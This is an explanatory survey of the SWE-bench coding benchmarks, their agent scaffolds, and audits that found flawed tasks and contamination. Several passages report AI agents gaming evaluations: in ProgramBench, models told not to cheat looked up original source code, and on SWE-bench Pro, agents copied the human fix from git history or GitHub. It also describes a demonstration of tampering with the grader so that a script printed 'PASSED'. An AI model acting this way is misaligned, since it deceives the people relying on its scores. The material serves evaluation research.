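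Another repair in Requests, this time by SWE-Llama, passed all 81 tests, but Jimenez and colleagues doubted that a human reviewer would like it. It used a basic Python function instead of the project's own version, which also handled cases that the issue did not cover. They called the model "lucky". In a real project, a reviewer could have asked the model for a change, but SWE-bench has no such exchange. It also does not require the model to write tests, although every human contributor in the benchmark wrote them.

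Unclear requirements are mostly missing too. A task can enter SWE-bench only if somebody understood the issue well enough to write a fix and tests for it. This excludes vague complaints that nobody acted on or that led to long discussion but no code. The model also cannot ask the user what they meant. Requiring a fix and tests still let through some tasks that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, were hard or impossible to solve, which is why the Verified version exists.

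Every project in SWE-bench is written mainly in Python, and only 5.6% of the tasks include an image. Bug reports about websites and apps often come with a screenshot, because describing a misplaced button in words is slow. Later versions of the benchmark address some of these gaps.

### Lite, Multimodal and Multilingual

The SWE-bench team first tackled the cost of running the benchmark. In March 2024, it released SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks. The team removed tasks with images or links, issues of fewer than 40 words, tests that check the wording of error messages, or fixes that change more than one file or more than three places in a file. It then drew the 300 at random from the rest.

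Lite seems easier than the full benchmark, although the team describes it as preserving the same range of difficulty. It leaves out every repair that spans several files, and all six models the team tried on both versions scored higher on Lite. Claude 2, for instance, scored about 2% on the full benchmark and 3% on Lite. A Lite score is therefore not a good estimate of a score on the full benchmark. Lite became the most common version for a while, and the best result on it rose from 3% to 43% in the year after SWE-bench's release.

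In June 2024 the SWE-bench team moved the evaluation harness into Docker containers, as InterCode had done.

SWE-bench Multimodal, released in October 2024, added issues with images and used JavaScript instead of Python. Yang, Jimenez and their co-authors collected 135,000 pull requests from 17 JavaScript projects that display visual content such as maps, diagrams and web pages. Of these, 1,478 had an image or video in the issue or the tests, and the team could install and run 679. This time they ran each task's tests ten times and removed tests that gave inconsistent results, leaving 643 tasks. They also read every task, which the original team had not done, and removed 24 that were impossible. Of the final 619 tasks, 69 have tests that compare screenshots pixel by pixel. The SWE-bench team keeps the repairs and tests for the main part of Multimodal private, which limits how much developers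 can tune their systems to the benchmark.

Two models reached the best score, 12.2%. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 92% on HumanEval. Images explain only part of the difficulty. Removing them from the roughly 100 development tasks lowered the score of one version of SWE-agent by three points with either model.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the four best open-source scaffolds from the SWE-bench leaderboard work on JavaScript. They gave up on two, AutoCodeRover and Moatless, whose tools depended too heavily on the structure of Python code. AutoCodeRover even had built-in knowledge of particular SWE-bench projects. A third, Agentless, solved none of the development tasks until the team spent 15 hours writing a new component for it. It then scored 6.2% at best, about the same as a single attempt with BM25, which scored 6.0%. SWE-agent was the only one that worked on JavaScript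 with small changes.

The team built SWE-agent, and the developers of Agentless might have adapted Agentless better than the team did. But a system that scores well on Python and cannot run on JavaScript is surely tuned to the benchmark, whoever does the comparison. Models have since improved a lot on these tasks too. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal* lists 59.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, a figure Anthropic obtained with its own harness.

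SWE-bench Multilingual extends the original method to nine languages, including Java, Rust and C. Kabir Khandpur, who built it with the SWE-bench team, hand-picked 300 tasks from 42 projects. He filtered more strictly than the original, rejecting issues that did not describe the problem in enough detail and tasks whose tests would fail a valid solution, for example by requiring one particular error message.

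With SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these tasks, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. It did best on Rust, at 58%, and worst on C and C++, at 29%. Khandpur concludes that language models are better at Python than at other languages. The gap between the two benchmarks is consistent with his conclusion, but he tested only one model. Each language also has just over 40 tasks, and nobody has checked that the tasks are equally hard across languages.

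Multilingual is still biased towards small repairs, and its median gold patch changes only ten lines. Khandpur attributes this to the method, because looking for well-defined problems with unambiguous tests favors small changes. Any benchmark built this way will therefore contain few of the large, loosely specified jobs that take up much of a programmer's time.

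## SWE-agent: how the interface changes what a model can do

The models in the first SWE-bench experiments could not run anything, so the obvious next step was to let them use a computer. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave models an ordinary Linux shell, the program that runs typed commands, and found that it suited them poorly. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it doesn't warn the model if an edit breaks the code.

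Human programmers get around this with editors that color the code, underline mistakes and jump between files. Yang and colleagues proposed treating language models as a new kind of user that needs different software. A person can skim past irrelevant lines, but a model has to process everything a command prints, which costs money and can distract it. The researchers call the part of the scaffold between the model and the machine the agent-computer interface. It consists of the commands available to the model and the format of their results.

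### The viewer, search, editor and history

SWE-agent keeps the shell and adds ten commands. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line. Three commands search for file names or for text inside files. If a search finds more than 50 matches, it prints none of them and suggests a narrower query.

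To edit, the model gives the first and last line to replace and the new text. A linter, a program that checks code without running it, then looks for errors such as bad indentation or undefined names. If the edit introduced one, the editor discards the edit and prints the error, the code as it would have looked, and the original code. Otherwise, the viewer immediately shows the result. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of the error message. Without the rejected code, for instance, the model repeated the same edit more often.

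The check has a drawback. To remove an input from a function, a model must remove every use of that input first or in the same edit, because the half-finished change counts as an error.

SWE-agent also shortens the record that the model rereads at every step. It keeps the last five command outputs in full and reduces each older one to a single line, which removes old copies of files the model has since changed. The model's thoughts and commands stay in the record. At each step, the model writes a thought and then a command, following the ReAct pattern.

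### A run on the Requests library

A user reported that Requests, a library for fetching web pages, failed when a program supplied the word GET as raw bytes. Requests turned `b'GET'` into text that included the `b` and the quotation marks, and the web server returned "404 Not Found".

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed this in ten commands. It searched for `sessions.py`, the file named in the issue, and got two matches, one in a folder of build output. It opened the other and saw the first 100 of 671 lines. The faulty call was not among them, so the agent searched the file for `builtin_str`, found it on line 428 and jumped there. It edited the code to convert bytes to ordinary text first. Next it created a script, filled it with a request that used `b'GET'`, and ran it. The request succeeded. The agent deleted the script and submitted a patch that passed all the required tests.

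The agent wrote its script only after the repair, so it never saw the script fail. It also did not run the project's own tests. It missed `to_native_string`, a function in Requests that already did the conversion and that the human contributor used. The function's name was on line 21 of the file, among the first lines the agent had opened.

A run on another project exposed a fault in the interface. The agent searched for `--notes`, and the search command passed this text to a standard Linux tool, which treated the dashes as the start of an option and failed. The agent repeated the command and got the same error before searching for `notes` instead.

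### The 2024 results

Yang and colleagues compared SWE-agent with the earlier retrieval method and with an agent that had only the shell. Resolve rates are percentages, and the costs are averages over successful runs:

| Method and model | Full SWE-bench | Lite | Cost on Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31 | 2.67 | $0.13 |
| Retrieval, Claude 3 Opus | 3.79 | 4.33 | $0.25 |
| Shell only, GPT-4 Turbo | – | 11.00 | $1.46 |
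| SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47 | 18.00 | $1.67 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 10.46 | 13.00 | $2.18 |

With GPT-4 Turbo on Lite, an agent that ran shell commands in a loop scored about eight points higher than retrieval, and SWE-agent's special interface added another seven. The team's headline figure for the interface is 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent, whose prompt included a worked example, with a shell agent whose prompt did not. When neither prompt has an example, the gap is nine points.

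The costs look low because they leave out failures. On the full benchmark, a successful run cost $1.59 on average and an unsuccessful one $2.52. With seven failures for every success, each repair cost about $19 when failed runs are included.

The team then changed one part of the interface at a time, again with GPT-4 Turbo on Lite:

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
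| None | 18.0 | – |
| No editor | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| Full history | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| No worked example | 16.3 | 1.7 |

The search experiment is the best evidence that models need different tools from people. The agent scored lower with a search that showed one match at a time, as in editors such as VSCode, than with no search commands. It tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context. The editor mattered most, and without it SWE-agent scored slightly lower than the plain shell, so the other parts of the interface helped little without it.

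Some of the smaller losses are weak evidence, since 1.7 points is only five tasks out of 300. Six runs of the unchanged agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. The total was stable, but the agent solved a somewhat different set of tasks each time. Across the six runs, it solved 32.7% of the 300 tasks at least once.

Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 failed runs by cause. Its labels matched theirs on 87% of a hand-labeled sample of only 15 runs. In 52% of the failures, the agent wrote a repair that was wrong or too narrow. In another 23.4%, it got stuck making one failed edit after another. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after the syntax check rejected it once.

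Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21, so the team doubted that a bigger budget would help much. In the largest group of failures, the agent reached a sensible place in the code but wrote the wrong change, so a better interface would not have helped much there either.

### mini-SWE-agent and the return to the shell

A year later the same team built mini-SWE-agent, which leaves out nearly everything the team had added to SWE-agent, including the viewer, search commands, editor and syntax check. It runs each shell command as a separate process and never shortens the history. The developers say in *mini-swe-agent*, their description of the package on PyPI, that models have improved so much that most of the special tools are no longer needed. The core is 100 lines long, but the whole package has about 9,000, according to Willison.

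The developers report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and newer models have scored much higher. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.0% on September 1, 2026, at $1.29 per task. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

Most of the gain since 2024 must therefore have come from the models. GPT-4 Turbo with only a shell solved 11% of Lite, and Claude Opus 5 with little more than a shell solved 97% of Verified. The task sets differ, but no plausible difference in difficulty explains an 86-point gap.

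Scaffolds did make a large difference for older models. GPT-4o solved 23.0% of Verified in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, according to a comparison by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*. The gap between minimal and richer scaffolds has since narrowed and in some cases reversed. The first three rows below come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, and the last two from Vals AI. All figures are percentages of Verified:

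| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Richer scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 (SWE-agent with tools) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 (SWE-agent with tools) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 (developer's own) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 76.4 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 85.8 (Claude Code) |

In the runs in the last two rows, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, spent less than half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent did. They may have done less work, so these results don't show that they are worse scaffolds.

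The scaffold can still matter a great deal on harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark in the same style. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a bare command line and 54.7% in Codex, while GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. One possible reason is that OpenAI makes both the models and Codex and can fit them to each other. The choice of scaffold also made a large difference on CORE-Bench, the CITP team's test of whether agents can reproduce published research.

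It is hard to say exactly how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the interface, because developers now train models on records of agents at work. A model trained on thousands of small edits in a shell has less need for an editor that makes them easy, so training has probably replaced some of the help that SWE-agent's interface provided.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats agent-computer interfaces as a temporary fix and proposes redesigning software itself for agents. The success of mini-SWE-agent weakens the case for such a redesign, at least in coding, because current models do very well with a command line designed for people decades ago.

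Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, extracted commands from the model's text. Version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format instead, and the SWE-bench team warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

### SWE-smith: from benchmark tasks to training tasks

Developers can also use tasks like those in SWE-bench to train agents. The agent can attempt a task many times, and the developer trains a model on the runs that pass the tests. Getting enough tasks was difficult because the SWE-bench method rejects nearly all pull requests. SWE-Gym used that method on 11 other projects and collected only about 2,400 training tasks.

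SWE-smith reverses the order by setting up one environment for a repository whose code works and then breaking the code in many different ways. SWE-agent does the installation, and a person checks the result, which takes about eight minutes per repository. A program then applies each candidate bug, runs the tests, and keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails. Finally, a model writes an issue describing the bug.

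Changing "greater than or equal to" back to "greater than" in the repaired `format_size` function, for example, would make a SWE-smith task. The team used five methods to make bugs. The last column shows how a small model, with 7 billion parameters, scored on Verified after training on successful runs of each type, capped at 507 per type to keep the comparison fair:

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Score after training |
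|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| A program alters the code's structure | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| Several bugs combined | 96.9% | 10,092 | – |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |

Bugs that a model added on request were the least useful for training. The differences among the other three types the team tested were well within the margin of error.

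SWE-smith has 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories, none of them among the 12 in SWE-bench. Building it took one author about 20 hours and cost $1,360, which included issue descriptions for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Tasks from the same repository share an environment, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. The team estimates that the SWE-bench method would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

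For the main experiment, the team ran SWE-agent with strong models, mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 8,686 of the tasks. About 36% of the attempts succeeded. The team kept at most three successful runs per task, 5,016 in total, because too many runs on easy tasks made the trained model worse. Training on these runs raised the score of Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 6.8% to 40.2% on Verified. That was the best result for an open model at the time, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in SWE-agent.

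Researchers still disagree about whether artificial bugs are as good as real ones for training. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on 500 successful runs, it scored 28.2%, about eight points more than a model trained on a similar number from SWE-Gym. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) later found SWE-smith slightly worse than SWE-Gym, although SWE-smith has far more tasks. That paper promotes a large collection of real tasks, which raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on Verified from 22% to 64%.

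Companies that build models have taken an interest in this work. SWE-smith co-author Binyuan Hui worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) cites both SWE-smith and mini-SWE-agent.

Training of this kind changes what a benchmark score means, even if no test task leaks into the training data. A model that has practiced on thousands of clearly described bugs with tests will be good at fixing them, so its score may rise faster than its ability to do programming work in other forms.

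### CodeClash and ProgramBench

The team's next two benchmarks drop the issue description. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), two models each write a program to compete in a game such as poker or a battle between robot tanks. In each round, each model gets up to 30 turns in mini-SWE-agent to improve its program, and then the programs play each other. The models receive the logs and start the next round. They keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they wrote into their own files, and they don't have access to the opponent's code.

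Eight models met in every pairing, in six games, with ten tournaments of 15 rounds each. That makes 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The team rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ depends on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. A 29-point lead means winning about 54% of tournaments, so the top models were close. Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. The order changed from game to game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fourth at poker.

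Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. The team takes this as a sign that models are bad at rethinking a failed strategy, but part of the drop occurs because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. The team found better evidence by reading the runs, where models often invented reasons for a defeat or changed code without checking that the change helped. The models' files also became messier and more repetitive over time.

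Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win a single round against one expert's program. The team later had models climb a ladder of human-written programs. None reached the top, but GPT-5 mini got to number 57 of 58 in one game and 260 of 264 in another. If the numbers count up from the weakest program, as the team's comparison of the models implies, only a few human programs ranked above it.

Yang, Lieret and Press were working at Meta by the time *ProgramBench* came out in May 2026. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give an agent a finished program and its manual, but not its source code, and ask it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent chooses the programming language and design. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, then compare the two programs' behavior.

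None of the nine models tested fully solved a single task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. In Vals AI's runs, the same model solved 82% of SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. The models scored zero partly because one failed test out of hundreds is enough to fail a task. Some models also stopped early. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 steps per task out of a permitted 1,000. Stronger models have come out since May, so these scores are probably out of date.

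The agents had no internet access, which they could have used to cheat. When Yang and colleagues allowed it in a separate test and told the models not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating by the three stronger models on 20% to 36% of the tasks. Most of it was looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the rate of cheating is uncertain.

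Yang and colleagues point out that their method for making ProgramBench tasks can also produce training data.

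## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: adoption, audits and withdrawal

While the Princeton team moved on to new kinds of benchmark, AI companies settled on a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI had helped to clean up. OpenAI had started using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework to judge how far its models could work alone, and found that some of the tasks looked impossible. In one, a scikit-learn user had noticed that a function accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it. The hidden tests required the function to warn users, in one exact wording, that the option was deprecated. The maintainers had chosen that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees.

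### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

Impossible tasks make a model look weaker than it is, and for a company checking for risky abilities, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task on whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3.

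The reviewers found the issue too vague in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review, which left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random. It released the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, with Jimenez and Yang among the authors. Most of its tasks are short. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour.

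GPT-4o's best score doubled, from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of short tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated length, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Companies soon reported Verified scores with most new models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*.

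After that, progress seemed to stall until Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had thought it clear that scores would level off well below 100%. By September, models from three companies had passed 96% in Vals AI's runs. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 96.4% at ten cents per task.

### The February 2026 audit

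In February 2026, when the best SWE-bench Verified score was still 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI staff ran the o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. Some of those may have tests so weak that an incorrect fix passes.

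In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one example, a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the type of each value, such as "String". The human contributor wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model can make the diagrams correct and still fail because the test file crashes before it checks anything.

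Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for things the issue had not asked for. For example, one pull request fixed three separate issues with SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. The tests cover all three issues, but the SWE-bench task includes the text of only one, which reports that the function misses the solution $x = 0$. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had assorted problems.

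OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Later models must therefore have either guessed what the hidden tests required or been exposed to it beforehand.

### The contamination probe

OpenAI suspected that models had been trained on some of the answers, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a new option named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding an option of that name in version 4.1 or 4.2. This is the audit's best evidence of contamination, because it shows the model using memorized information while working on the task.

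To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For the answers that revealed the most, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details itself.

All three models reproduced memorized material from benchmark tasks. Given part of a sentence from a Django issue about logging in without a username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition from the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the issue title does not mention. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the new pattern for valid usernames, with line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines from an Astropy task and the programmer's comment above them.

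The Astropy example is weak evidence that Claude had seen SWE-bench, because the gold patch only deletes code and Claude recited the deleted lines. Any agent working on the task would find those lines in the repository, so reciting them shows only that Claude had seen Astropy's source code. The Django examples do involve the fix, but a model could have learned it from any later version of Django without seeing SWE-bench.

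OpenAI published these examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks produced similar ones, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to a model's score. OpenAI also tested whether a model can recite a fix under persistent questioning, which is different from using it unprompted. It left out reasoning models, the kind that companies now use for coding.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorization affected scores in its technical report on Claude Mythos Preview. A checker built on Claude compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the tasks with suspicious patches and scored the models again. At a setting that removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was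 13 points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement between the two models, though it found signs that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but it gives little indication of how much memorization raised both scores. The checker looks for copied code, so it would probably miss a model that remembered only the name `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself.

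### SWE-bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built it with longer tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Since narrow tests were a known problem, each task comes with written requirements and a description of the functions that the tests will call. The public part has 731 tasks.

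For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI also tested models on private code from companies. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Contamination of the public tasks would produce such a gap, but the private tasks may simply be harder.

The best public score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. R&D World attributes the 80.3% to Claude Mythos 5 and lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. The highest figure since then is 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's page that collects companies' own results. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses the same scaffold for every model, the top score in September was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold.

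In July OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, agents built on Codex ran tests and explored the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

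Some tests were too strict, and some checked for things the instructions left out. In other tasks the instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an OpenLibrary task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test expects two. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

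OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro, five months after making it, and did not name a successor.

### How a model can pass a broken task

The best score at the time of the audit was higher than the share of sound tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound, and a model that scores 80.3% must get at least

$$80.3 - (100 - 27.4) = 7.7$$

points from broken tasks. In whole tasks, the model solved 587, only 531 were sound, and so at least 56 of its successes were on broken ones. With the engineers' figure of 34.1%, the minimum rises to 14.4 points, or 105 tasks. These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. Each sound task it failed means one more success on a broken task.

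Weak tests, which cover too little and so make a task easier to pass, explain only some of these points. By the agents' count, they were the main fault in about 30 tasks. Even if the model solved all of those and every sound task, it must also have passed 26 tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. By the engineers' count, it must have passed about 36 such tasks.

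Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models rate whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro go beyond what the agent is told. Both models rated 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks as overspecified in this way. The top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard still solved an average of 31% of its overspecified tasks, compared with 88% of the rest. A good guess may be enough for some of these tasks, because a strict test often requires one of a few reasonable choices, and a model that has read a lot of code tends to make the usual one.

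If a model also solved 31% of the broken tasks in Pro, it would gain 8.5 points from them and would still need to solve almost 99% of the sound tasks to reach 80.3%. So the model that scored 80.3% probably passed more than 31% of the tasks that OpenAI calls broken. OpenAI may also have judged some tasks too harshly, since "broken" covers everything from a contradiction to an awkward omission.

Memory is another explanation, and some agents copied the answer. In both SWE-bench and Pro, each repository's history originally included versions saved after the human repair. An agent could display the repair with one command or download it from GitHub, and CAIS found agents doing both on Pro. CAIS replaced the history with a single saved version and blocked GitHub, but warned that stronger models might discover other ways to find the repair.

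*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at Scale AI, reports that one leading model copied the human repair word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would add almost 16 percentage points to a score on a 731-task benchmark. A company's own score on Pro is therefore hard to interpret unless the company states whether its agent could reach the internet.

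Memorizing or copying the human fix helps an agent most on tasks with strict tests. The human fix passes these tests because its author wrote them to go with it, but a programmer who has only the instructions may well fail them. A benchmark with many such tasks therefore favors agents that have seen the answers.

### Wrong repairs that pass and right ones that fail

Researchers outside the AI companies had found faulty tests in Verified before OpenAI did. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) tested patches from three agents with the project tests that the harness skips. On average, 7.8% of the patches previously counted as successes failed these tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points. This evidence is hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

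*UTBoost* (2025), by other researchers, used a language model to generate new tests and fixed a fault in how the harness read test results. The two changes exposed 169 wrong patches that had passed Verified and changed 11 of its 45 leaderboard positions. The top two agents had been less than a point apart, so even a few wrong verdicts could change the order.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified. They first added tests for code that the existing tests never reached. Then they generated patches that looked right but were wrong, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

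Correcting the tests can also raise scores. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. With the looser tests, 61% of these patches passed, enough to raise an agent's score by up to 12 points. One of the tasks, from Django, is to stop a date field from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The original test accepts only a fix that returns the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue.

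Both corrections are probably too large. The new tests in *SWE-ABS* may reject some valid repairs, and looser tests accept some bad ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen sound tests, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Still, the errors in each direction are large enough that a gap of a few points between two agents on Verified is weak evidence of which one repairs code better. Passing is also a lower standard than a real project's. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

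### Scale AI's repaired version

In October 2026 Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues had 23 software engineers spend 404 hours judging the problems that automatic audits had found. Whenever they corrected an instruction after such a report, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a repair from the new text. They kept the correction only if that repair passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89:

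| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment at fault | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is two-thirds of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but the two counts are not comparable. In 223 tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the harness from running unrelated tests. The "tests too weak" row is small mainly because the engineers wrote no new tests and discarded nearly every task that needed them.

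Scale AI also changed how it runs agents. The old harness graded each patch in the same container where the agent had worked, so an agent could tamper with the grading. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a script that repaired nothing, replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and got full marks. The new harness copies the agent's patch into a clean container and grades it there. It also blocks the agent's internet access while the agent works, except for its connection to the model.

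On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. So Opus 5 can solve nearly all of these tasks without looking up the fix online, although it may remember some fixes from training. The way the tasks were selected also helped Opus 5. To find defects, the team ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and had a judge model decide whether each failure was due to the model or the task. Tasks that Opus 5 failed were therefore more likely to be examined for defects, and some were repaired or discarded.

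### Who benefits from an audit

OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop both benchmarks. When it withdrew from Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the best score it cited. When it withdrew from Pro, Anthropic's best model led GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points. This may explain the timing, but the benchmarks' faults are real. Scale AI, which had a strong reason to defend Pro, later repaired or discarded most of its tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University found a larger share of overspecified tasks than OpenAI did.

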